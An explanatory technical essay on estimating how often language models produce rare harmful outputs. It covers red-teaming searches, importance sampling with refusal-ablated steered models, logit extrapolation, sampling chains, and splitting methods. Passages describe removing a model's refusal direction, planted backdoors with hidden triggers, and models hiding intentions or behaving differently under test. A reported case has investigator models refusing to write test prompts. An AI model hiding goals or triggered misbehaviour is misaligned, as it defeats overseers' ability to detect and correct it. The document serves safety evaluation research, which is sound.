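The usual defence of searching is that finding a case proves the behaviour is possible. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that it is useful to know a certain framing causes an undesirable behaviour, even if the scenario is artificial. This defence is sound if "possible" means more than having a probability above zero.

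Finding a case of the behaviour proves that someone can write a prompt that produces it within a practical number of samples. The case also gives the developer something to reproduce and fix. Forecasts don't supply such a case, and neither do upper limits on the behaviour's rate calculated from tests in which it never appeared.

How much a case adds to the failure rate depends on how often its prompt is sent. If a model fails half the time on a prompt that makes up one in ten million requests, that prompt causes one failure in 20 million requests. A product with a million requests a day would have one such failure about every 20 days, compared with a hundred failures a day in the running example.

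Searching for types of prompt instead of exact wordings can make the cases more realistic. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories of user queries that are general enough to appear in real use but specific enough to cause failures reliably. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes SURF, a tool that searches over combinations of prompt attributes and needs no access to the model's internals.

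To measure prevalence, a tester still needs real or realistic traffic. Schwettmann suggests using real user data where it is available and simulated users where it isn't. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on a Transluce evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in mental distress. The evaluation found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. This comparison was possible because the evaluation measured rates across many models, though the rates are only as realistic as the simulated users.

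### When a search finds nothing

Burzyński and colleagues show that a failed search can be badly misleading, because another method may often elicit the same behaviour. They chose prohibited behaviours that hadn't appeared in thousands of rollouts prompted by an investigator with no reinforcement learning. They then trained investigators on each behaviour separately, in twelve combinations of behaviour and target. Investigators rewarded with the propensity bound clearly succeeded in only one combination. Investigators that first practised on easier versions of the target had some success in all twelve. In one combination, the propensity-bound search failed in all three training runs, while the other method succeeded on 61 percent of attempts.

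The investigators often refused to write the prompts, so their zeros were weak evidence about the target. Refusals weren't the only problem, since removing them produced a success in only one of three further runs. The propensity bound did better when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which search to trust. With that training, it succeeded on 60.0 and 62.8 percent of attempts at new behaviours on the two targets, compared with 44.2 and 54.3 percent for the rival method.

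Google DeepMind's agents also missed a planted behaviour. They compared the small open model Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found several differences that seemed real, such as shorter and plainer answers, but never the planted one. The team attributes this to the altered model's training, which also changed many things that were easier to notice. That explanation is fair, but ordinary training also changes many things at once, so a dangerous change could be missed in the same way.

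A failed search therefore shows only that this investigator, with this budget and this judge, did not find the behaviour. The 3/n rule doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate in use here, because the investigator's prompts are not a random sample of users' prompts.

A developer can learn more from a search by first measuring how often it finds behaviours that are known to be there. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that its agents uncovered hidden goals in such tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour. If the search finds 80 percent of comparable planted behaviours, a failed search lowers that chance to 17 percent. If it finds 10 percent, the chance falls only to 47 percent. These figures hold only if the real behaviour is about as hard to find as the planted ones, which the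 developer has no direct way to check.

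## How can the chance of a rare answer to one prompt be estimated?

A search or a benchmark can supply a worrying prompt, but the tester must still estimate how often the model answers it badly. If the chance is one in 10,000, measuring it to within about 10 percent by counting bad answers takes a million rollouts. A tester who can read the model's probabilities, or who has a less safe version of the same model, can sometimes get a usable estimate from a few hundred rollouts.

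The oldest shortcut is importance sampling, which reweights answers drawn from a proposal model. Physicists first used it in 1950 to estimate the chance that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield, according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021).

### Turning the sum into a weighted average

The weighted average behind the propensity bound follows from the definition of the elicitation probability if we multiply and divide each term by Q(y | x):

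p(x) = the sum of P(y | x) × J(x, y) over all answers y

= the sum of Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × J(x, y) over all answers y.

The last line is an average over answers drawn from the proposal model. The tester therefore samples k answers from that model, has the judge label them, and computes

estimate = (1/k) × the sum of w(y) × J(x, y) over the k answers, where w(y) = P(y | x) / Q(y | x).

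The ratio w(y) is the answer's weight. If the proposal model gives an answer 5,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. Computing P(y | x) by teacher forcing takes one forward pass through the original model per answer.

In the alarm example, the weights are 0.0018 for "Switch it off", 0.005 for "Turn it off" and 0.011 for the other wordings. Their average over the proposal model's answers is 0.004, which equals the elicitation probability. The propensity bound gave 0.0032.

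The proposal model must have some chance of giving any bad answer the original model could give (the two models must share support). Otherwise, the proposal model's samples will never include some of those answers, no matter how many the tester draws. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so two models with the same vocabulary meet this condition unless the tester truncates the proposal model's sampling.

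When the condition holds, the estimate is unbiased, which means the average estimate would approach the true probability if the tester repeated the whole procedure many times. A typical single estimate can still be far from that probability.

### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

Suppose someone asks for a scam email, and the original model writes one with probability 0.0001 and the proposal model with probability 0.5. Suppose too that, when they do write one, the two models have the same probability of using any particular wording. Every scam email then has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 500 samples from the proposal model, about 250 will be scam emails, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001.

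The standard error is about 4.5 percent of the estimate. Counting would require five million rollouts for the same precision, and 500 ordinary rollouts would have a 95 percent chance of containing no scam email.

Now suppose the original model can also give the same help by declining to write the email, then telling a story in which a character reads one aloud. It does this with probability 0.001, ten times as often as it writes the plain email. The proposal model hardly ever declines, so it tells such a story only once in a million answers. The true elicitation probability is now 0.0011.

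Each story has a weight of 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000, but only about one run in 2,000 will include a story among its 500 samples. In all the other runs, the estimate is still about 0.0001, an eleventh of the true value. When a run does include a story, the story adds 1,000 / 500 = 2 to the estimate, so the tester gets an impossible probability of about 2. The average over all runs is 0.0001 + 2/2,000 = 0.0011, the true value, so the method is unbiased even though almost every run gives an estimate that is too low.

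A typical run would not warn the tester, because the scam emails all have the same weight and the estimated standard error is still 4.5 percent. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse this failure in general. With too few samples, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the one being measured, while the sample variance looks normal. Here the smaller event is writing a plain scam email. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) likewise concludes that variance is a poor measure of accuracy in problems with long tails.

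Choi and Glynn also find that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the original's bad answers and the proposal model. At 20 nats, the gap in the earlier 200-token example, the tester needs about e^20 samples, or nearly 500 million. So a proposal model has to stay close to the original as well as misbehave often.

The same thing happens when a tester widens the definition of harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using a small model trained on children's stories. The researchers built a proposal model for stories that a classifier scored as highly toxic, and the estimate was within 3.2 percent of the true rate. They then lowered the toxicity threshold so that milder stories also counted, and reused the same samples. The true rate rose to 0.000289, but the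 estimate reached only 0.000121, missing 58 percent of the probability, because the proposal model rarely produced the milder stories.

A tester can partly guard against this by also drawing some ordinary rollouts. In the scam example, 5,000 rollouts would contain five or six harmful answers on average, whereas a rate of 0.0001 would produce about one for every two batches of that size. But this check helps only if the missed answers are fairly common. If the stories had a probability of one in a million, neither method would find them.

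A developer comparing two versions of a model can miss a new kind of bad answer that training has added. If only the new version produces the stories, a proposal model built for the old version will give an estimate of about 0.0001 for both versions, although the real risk has risen elevenfold.

### Building an unsafe proposal model

The best proposal model would give only bad answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p(x), so a single sample would give the exact probability. Sampling from such a model is impractical, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by altering the original.

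They begin with steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They record the activations after 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract one average from the other to get a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation associated with refusing. They compute several candidates from different layers and token positions, then choose one using a separate set of requests. Removing the chosen direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while barely changing its outputs on harmless ones.

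As the steered model generates text, the program removes a fraction λ of the activations' component along this direction, from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the component entirely. A larger λ makes harmful answers more common but takes the model further from the original, so the importance weights vary more.

Two adjustments bring the proposal model back towards the original. One is mixing. At each token, the program samples from

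(1 − α) × the steered model's probabilities + α × the original's probabilities.

This guarantees shared support, since no token's probability can fall below α times its original value. But the guarantee is weak for long answers. With α at one half, each token can multiply the weight by at most 2, so a hundred tokens could multiply it by as much as 2^100.

The other adjustment is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. From then on, P and Q give each token the same probability, so the rest of the answer cancels out of the weight. Suppose the steered model makes every token in a harmful answer 1.25 times as likely as the original does. Over 200 tokens, the weight would be about 4 × 10^−20. If the program switches back after ten tokens, the weight is about 0.1. Switching back early suits refusals because a model that has begun to comply will often continue.

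The tester still has to choose the steering strength, the mixing fraction and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate answers with randomly chosen settings and keep the harmful ones.
2. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the random settings.
3. For each candidate combination of settings, calculate the weighted average of the log-probabilities it gives these answers.
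4. Choose the combination with the highest average.

The procedure needs only a forward pass for each answer and candidate, with no new sampling. Angell and colleagues ran it on 10 percent of the harmful requests and used the settings it selected for all of them. However, a setting can score only for answers that appeared in the random batch. If none of the random settings produced a story containing a scam email, the procedure couldn't detect that the chosen model would miss such stories.

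### How accurate are the estimates?

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from each proposal model and compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary rollouts. Most estimates agreed with the counts across five models. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. This reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the scam example, where every harmful answer had the same weight.

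The comparison left out every request that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 rollouts, which was most of the requests for two of the five models. Testers most need an alternative to counting for these requests. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12, or one in 200 billion, which is too small to check by counting. It is safer to read this estimate as the probability of only the kinds of harmful answer the steered model wrote. The probability of any harmful answer could be much higher.

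Angell and colleagues also tested the method on two milder faults in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 leading but harmless questions for each fault, such as one about the mating habits of an invented tree octopus, and steered by adding a direction instead of removing one. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

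Building the steered model requires the original's weights, so outside testers can't use this method on most commercial models. Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the effect of the judge's false alarms. In the scam example, the original model almost always refuses and the proposal model refuses half the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 samples, that error adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, forty times the true probability of 0.0001. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the total.

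Liu and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with less success. Using 1,024 samples, their average estimate was 31 percent too low for a disinformation request and 44 percent too low for one about hate and harassment. For a request about illegal goods, it was more than twice the true rate. A poor proposal model probably explains these results. The proposal model gave harmful answers to the disinformation request in 2.3 percent of samples, compared with 2.6 percent for the original model, so the alteration hadn't made harmful answers more common. The test shows that the method is hard to set up, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the method is with a good proposal model.

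Angell and colleagues also need examples of harmful behaviour to steer the model and choose its settings. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that such examples can themselves be rare and hard to get. They instead train a copy of the model towards the event, using a score that changes smoothly with the copy's parameters. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program adjusts it during training based on how evenly the importance weights are spread.

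Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events involving the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting, with training included.

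The individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples for events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That might be good enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But these estimates were for the appearance of a token, which is easier to define, and to train towards, than harmful advice. Checking that the weights are evenly spread wouldn't have revealed the missing stories in the scam example, because all the weights the tester saw were equal.

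### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Logit path extrapolation, the method Pernice and Aranguri introduced in May 2026, avoids weights altogether. It requires a less safe variant of the model, such as an "abliterated" one whose refusal direction someone has removed. At each token, the program runs both models and combines their logits:

logits(α) = α × the original's logits + (1 − α) × the variant's logits.

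Here α = 1 gives the original model and α = 0 gives the variant. This method interpolates between the two, whereas amplification uses a similar formula to extrapolate beyond the newer model. In the intermediate models, harmful answers are common enough to count. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is well below 1, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. They fit a line to this trend and extend it to α = 1.

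Suppose that 10 percent of answers comply at α = 0.5 and 1 percent at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in α, so extending the line gives about 0.0003 at α = 1, or one in 3,200. This estimate is sensitive to noise. If the tester draws 100 rollouts at α = 0.7 and happens to see three compliant answers instead of one, the estimate rises to about one in 200. Fitting the line to more values of α makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

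To find a starting point, the full procedure draws ten rollouts at α = 0.95, then ten at each lower value in steps of 0.05, until at least half of the answers comply. It then raises α back towards 1, drawing up to 100 rollouts at each step, and stops when none of them complies. The fit uses the compliance rates from this second pass.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Among the requests that drew no compliant answer in 100 rollouts, they tried to predict which would draw at least one in 100,000 rollouts. Extrapolation matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. AUROC measures only how well the method ranks the requests, so the estimated probabilities may still be inaccurate.

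Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampling drew from the abliterated model with no mixing, switching or choice of steering strength. This version is much weaker than the one Angell and colleagues recommend, so it is still unclear which method is better.

The main objection is that the variant may word its harmful answers differently from the original. In the scam example, a single token might decide between a refusal, a plain email and a story. The variant writes the email half the time and the story once in a million times. In the intermediate models with rates high enough to count in 100 rollouts, nearly all the harmful answers are plain emails. A line fitted to those rates gives between one and two in 10,000 at α = 1, but the true rate is eleven in 10,000. The stories overtake the emails only at values of α close to 1, where harmful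 answers of either type are too rare to appear in 100 rollouts.

Importance sampling also fails on this example, because both methods use another model's bad answers to draw conclusions about the original's. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. But their method works for any pass-or-fail test, including a conversation of several turns, because it requires only the failure rate at each value of α.

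### Rewriting an answer bit by bit

Markov chain Monte Carlo gets rare answers from the original model. It starts with an ordinary answer and changes it repeatedly, favouring changes that bring the answer closer to the behaviour of interest. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a form called transition path sampling, which comes from molecular simulation.

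The tester needs a score s(y) that measures how far an answer shows the behaviour. The aim is to sample answers in proportion to

P(y | x) × e^(b × s(y)),

where b sets how strongly to favour high scores. At each step, the program cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version scores at least as high, the program keeps it. If the score falls by d, the program keeps it with probability e^(−bd) and otherwise returns to the previous version. With b at 0.5, for example, it would accept a fall of 2 points 37 percent of the time and a fall of 10 points less than 1 percent of the time.

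The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model generated the new ending. The tester therefore needs only an interface that lets the model continue a partial answer, not access to weights or log-probabilities.

The program gradually raises b, which moves the answers further into the tail. To recover the original probabilities, it has to undo the bias at each level of b. It uses the answers that appear at two neighbouring levels to match the two sets of samples, and a chain of these overlaps leads back to ordinary sampling at b = 0.

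Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it would write text that is very hard to read, as scored by a standard readability formula, and how often it would write very probable or improbable text. They used about 400 million tokens for each test and generated about the same number by ordinary sampling for comparison.

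The method reached parts of the distribution orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did, and it gave narrower confidence intervals in the tails. Some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The hardest texts to read were mostly repetition, including one about a friend named "Trurururu" that soon became almost entirely the syllable "ru".

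This method is harder to use in safety tests, because a judge often labels answers only "harmful" or "harmless". If every answer the chain tries is harmless, they all get the same score and nothing guides the chain towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded substitute, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. But a poor substitute could mislead the search, as when counting weapon-related words might favour long refusals that discuss weapons.

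Chains can also get stuck. Dorman and colleagues' chains often stayed in repetitive text because almost any rewrite would lower the score. A rewrite near the start of an answer replaces nearly all the text that produced the high score, so the program rarely accepts one. This is a serious weakness if the opening words determine whether a model refuses. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose probabilities they had verified, and it never produced those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

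### Spending more samples on promising beginnings

Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, also draws every token from the original model. It generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. Each answer has a share of the total probability. In a promising group with few answers, the program copies answers and divides the group's probability among them. In a crowded group, it drops some answers and gives their shares to the rest. At the end, it adds up the shares of the harmful answers.

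The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by the toxicity score later was about twice as efficient as counting. Grouping by the score alone was less efficient than counting, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91 percent of runs.

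This method's advantage is that it doesn't depend on another model's definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity, their best versions stayed within about 2 percent of the true rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were off by 14 to 26 percent. But the requests tested on that model had failure rates between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, so the results don't show how well the method works on a large model when harm is much rarer.

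### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered model | The model's weights | The steered model gives every common type of bad answer | It misses a type and gives a low estimate that looks precise |
| Logit path extrapolation | All logits from the model and a less safe variant | The log of the failure rate falls in a straight line | The line bends where failures are too rare to count |
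| Markov chain sampling | The ability to have the model continue a partial answer | A graded score leads step by step to the behaviour | The chain gets stuck or never reaches the behaviour |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | The same, plus internal activations for the best results | Unfinished answers show signs of where they are heading | Poor grouping makes the estimate noisy or zero |

A developer looking for a hidden shift can tolerate a rough estimate, because an error of a factor of two or three will hardly obscure a hundredfold rise. Missing a whole type of answer is more dangerous, especially if training made that type more likely.

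With importance sampling, the developer can reduce this risk by building one proposal model from the old version and another from the new, then pooling their answers. An answer that only the new version is likely to give then has a better chance of appearing in the pool. Each answer's weight uses its average probability under the two proposal models. Teacher forcing gives the probability of every pooled answer under both versions, so the same samples provide an estimate for each version, and much of the sampling noise cancels when the two estimates are compared.

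## How can the chance be estimated when the rare thing is the input?

The methods in the last section all start from a prompt the tester already has. They don't help with a model that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, because almost any prompt the tester chooses will have an elicitation probability of zero. The tester instead needs to know how likely a failing prompt is to turn up.

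Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a formal problem, which they call low-probability estimation. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The problem has a distribution D over inputs, a model M that always gives the same output for the same input, and a check C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

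P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is a random input from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the "bad" output is a single target token. The program generates a string of random tokens, runs the model once, and checks whether the target token has the highest logit. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but using such a simple event let them check their estimates.

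The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another random English words, and another "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Apart from fixed parts such as "screamed:", each token is chosen independently of the others.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, 65,536 random inputs have about a one in 150 chance of producing it at least once.

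### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Importance sampling works for inputs as it does for answers, except that Q is now a distribution over inputs. Each input's weight is P(x) / Q(x), where P(x) is its probability under D.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds Q one token position at a time. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit. For token v at position i, it sets

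Qᵢ(v) proportional to Pᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T),

where sᵢ(v) is the token's average estimated effect and T controls how strongly to favour high scores. The effects depend on which other tokens are likely, so the program starts from the original distribution and alternates between scoring tokens and updating Q.

Suppose an input has 20 positions, each filled by A or B with equal probability, and the target appears only when all 20 are A. The chance of such an input is one in 1,048,576. If A scores 2 points higher than B and T is 1, the probability of an A at each position rises from 50 to 88 percent, and the probability of 20 As rises to 7.9 percent. A thousand samples would include about 79 triggering inputs, each with a weight of about 0.000012. Adding those weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, which matches the true chance.

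ITGIS fails when the effect comes from a combination of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no token has a high score alone. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit. It then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to change the input one token at a time. Dorman and colleagues used the same technique on answers. Wu and Hilton adapted the method for proposing changes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for text that gets past a model's safety training.

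An attacker needs only one triggering input, but an estimate has to account for all of them. If the search finds only one kind of triggering input, the estimate will usually be too low, as it was when the proposal model for scam emails rarely wrote stories.

### Extrapolating from activations

A search that finds no triggering input gives an estimate of zero, but Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need one. The tester runs random inputs through the model, fits a probability distribution to the values the model computes, and works out how often that distribution would produce the target.

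The simplest version measures how far the target's logit is below the highest one. If this gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve, the target would have the highest logit on about one in 3.5 million inputs. This estimate is very sensitive to error. With a standard deviation of 2.2, it would be one in 365,000. In the experiments, this version was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Hilton explained in *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, that a bell curve that fits the bulk of the distribution did not capture its tails well.

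Quadratic logit decomposition does better by recombining parts of real activations. It records the model's activations just before the last step, which converts them to logits. It splits each set of activations into a part along one direction, chosen for its effect on the target, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with that part. The method treats the two parts as independent and pairs each part along the direction with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

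Suppose the target wins only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 1,000 inputs. The sample would contain about 66 inputs with the unusual first part and 66 with the unusual remainder, but probably none with both. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 win, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If the two unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate will still be one in a million.

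Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The results also varied by distribution. For example, MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings, and ITGIS did much better on Spanish text.

### Why estimate without an example?

The Alignment Research Center still prefers methods that need no triggering input, because testers may be unable to produce the inputs that matter most. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves normally until those signs indicate that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit.

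Hilton proposes randomising the details. Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they fill in the name at random, and do the same for other facts. The resulting distribution may include an article that would convince the model, even if nobody samples it. An estimation method could then analyse the model's internals. It might identify three neurons that each respond to one detail and that produce the bad behaviour if all three fire. If each fires on one input in 1,000 and they are independent, the estimated probability of the bad behaviour is one in a billion, even though no one has seen all three fire together.

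Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case where estimating is much easier than searching. SHA-256, a standard function, scrambles any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the chance that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, because each bit is effectively a coin flip. Someone could plant a trigger by choosing a password, storing only its scrambled form in the model, and making the model misbehave when an input matches. No search would find the password, but someone who understood the mechanism could see that the probability of misbehaviour isn't zero.

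*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) argues that such estimates needn't be accurate. Its example is an engineering assistant that should never suggest anything that causes large-scale harm. The Center assumes that a harmless assistant couldn't produce such a complex plan by accident, while one that was hiding bad intentions would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. A rough estimate could then be enough to tell them apart. But if the program that recognises harmful plans raises false alarms about the harmless assistant more often than the dangerous one makes that mistake, the estimates won't distinguish them.

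Developers could also use the estimates to make a model safer, by training it to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the triggering inputs that the search found, which is already common practice. Activation extrapolation could in principle reduce a risk even when nobody has found an input that triggers it.

The main objection is that independence assumptions can be badly wrong. The Center describes a case where harm requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Multiplying gives 10^−40, but if all 20 respond to the same cause, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The Center's own counterexample is a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no function in two successive layers and checks whether the results agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time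 would treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50 percent chance of agreement.

The distribution can also leave out the input that matters. A model's behaviour might change only on an input that its testers don't know about or can't create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve. The Alignment Research Center accepts that randomising inputs won't catch every case like this. It hopes to build estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but has not yet done so.

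### Can analysis match sampling?

In the 2025 talk, Hilton summarised the programme as a conjecture called the "matching sampling principle". It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" method should be able to estimate it at least as well. Sampling relies on whatever caused an outcome in one example probably being present in others, and the cause can stay unidentified, whereas a mechanistic method requires finding the cause and reasoning from it. Hilton had no formal definition of "mechanistic" yet, but said most cases were easy to classify.

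The conjecture allows the method some advice about the model's structure. Without that advice, the method might have no efficient way to discover a backdoor. This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful in practice, since safety testers often have to look for a backdoor without such advice.

The early results were for networks much simpler than language models. For a one-layer network with random weights and random inputs, the researchers estimated the probability that every output is switched on. Their method approximates the outputs' distribution with polynomials and beat sampling both in theory and in a numerical check. Hilton said they were close to a similar result for networks with several layers, but hadn't shown that the principle holds for realistic language models.

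*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) describes a later result by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others. Their 2026 paper gives methods that can outperform sampling on wide multi-layer networks with random weights, including for some rare events. Random weights are the easy case because they contain no learned structure. Trained models contain a lot of it, and a trigger for bad behaviour would be part of that structure.

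### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, is an older technique that engineers use to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. It breaks the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next.

Take the target token whose logit trails by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The tester runs 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, which are all below about 7.4. The program makes copies of these and changes them at random, rejecting any change that pushes the gap back above 7.4, until it has 1,000 varied inputs below the threshold. It then keeps the best 100 of those, with gaps below about 5.3, and repeats the process. The next thresholds are about 3.8, 2.6, 1.5 and 0.5. In the last group of 1,000, the target token wins in about 287 cases, so the estimate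 is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.287 = 0.000000287,

or one in 3.5 million. This takes 6,400 model runs, because each new group reuses the 100 inputs that the program kept. The same number of ordinary random inputs would have about one chance in 550 of producing the target even once. The estimate also doesn't assume that the gap follows a bell curve.

Splitting needs a score that improves gradually as inputs get closer to causing the event. If the trigger works like a password, a near miss scores no better than any other wrong input, so splitting would have no way to move toward the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that other researchers have used splitting to test image classifiers, but that the method still has to find inputs that trigger the failure.

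### Splitting activations instead of text

Splitting is harder to apply to text than to images, because there are no small steps between one token and another. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by splitting the activations just before the model's last step. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works as follows:

1. Run random inputs through the model, record these activations, and fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve.
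2. Score each set of activations by the target's logit minus the highest rival logit.
3. Raise the threshold in stages, as in the example above, until the score reaches zero.
4. At each stage, vary the surviving activations in small steps that keep them typical of the fitted distribution.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. Both search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't, but its estimates were generally too high, especially for these tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

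GA-AMLS has two weaknesses that more computation won't fix. The fitted distribution treats the activations' coordinates as independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate how often extreme values occur together. The method may also reach the target through activations that no actual text would produce, in which case its estimate includes cases that can't happen.

### Which error costs more?

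To compare methods, researchers need to decide how bad each error is. With a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton scored errors by the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in a real case wouldn't have those probabilities.

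Their alternative, the shifted-power loss, stays finite at zero. It adds up a penalty over every value t between the true probability and the estimate. The penalty at each value is

(distance from t to the true probability) / (t + ε)^α.

The small number ε stops the denominator from reaching zero, and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Parulekar and Liu then rescale the total so that a tenfold error costs about the same for a common event as for a rare one. With ε at zero, the costs are:

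| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (the Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The best method depends on the choice of α. With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat GA-AMLS, because it tends to overestimate and overestimates were penalized lightly. The adjustment probably contributed to the search methods' lead in Wu and Hilton's ranking, because it turned their zeros into reasonable estimates.

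A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates risk, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. But overestimates are less helpful for detecting a hidden shift. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimates the rarest events most, so it would exaggerate the old version's risk more than the new version's and make a hundredfold rise look smaller than it is.

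The true probabilities used for scoring are imprecise at the bottom of the range. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error is about 48 percent of the true value. That is still much smaller than the methods' typical errors.

### RARETRAP

Two groups have tried splitting on full-size models. Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. They looked for two faults that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both faults can naturally be scored by degree, so splitting can work towards them in stages.

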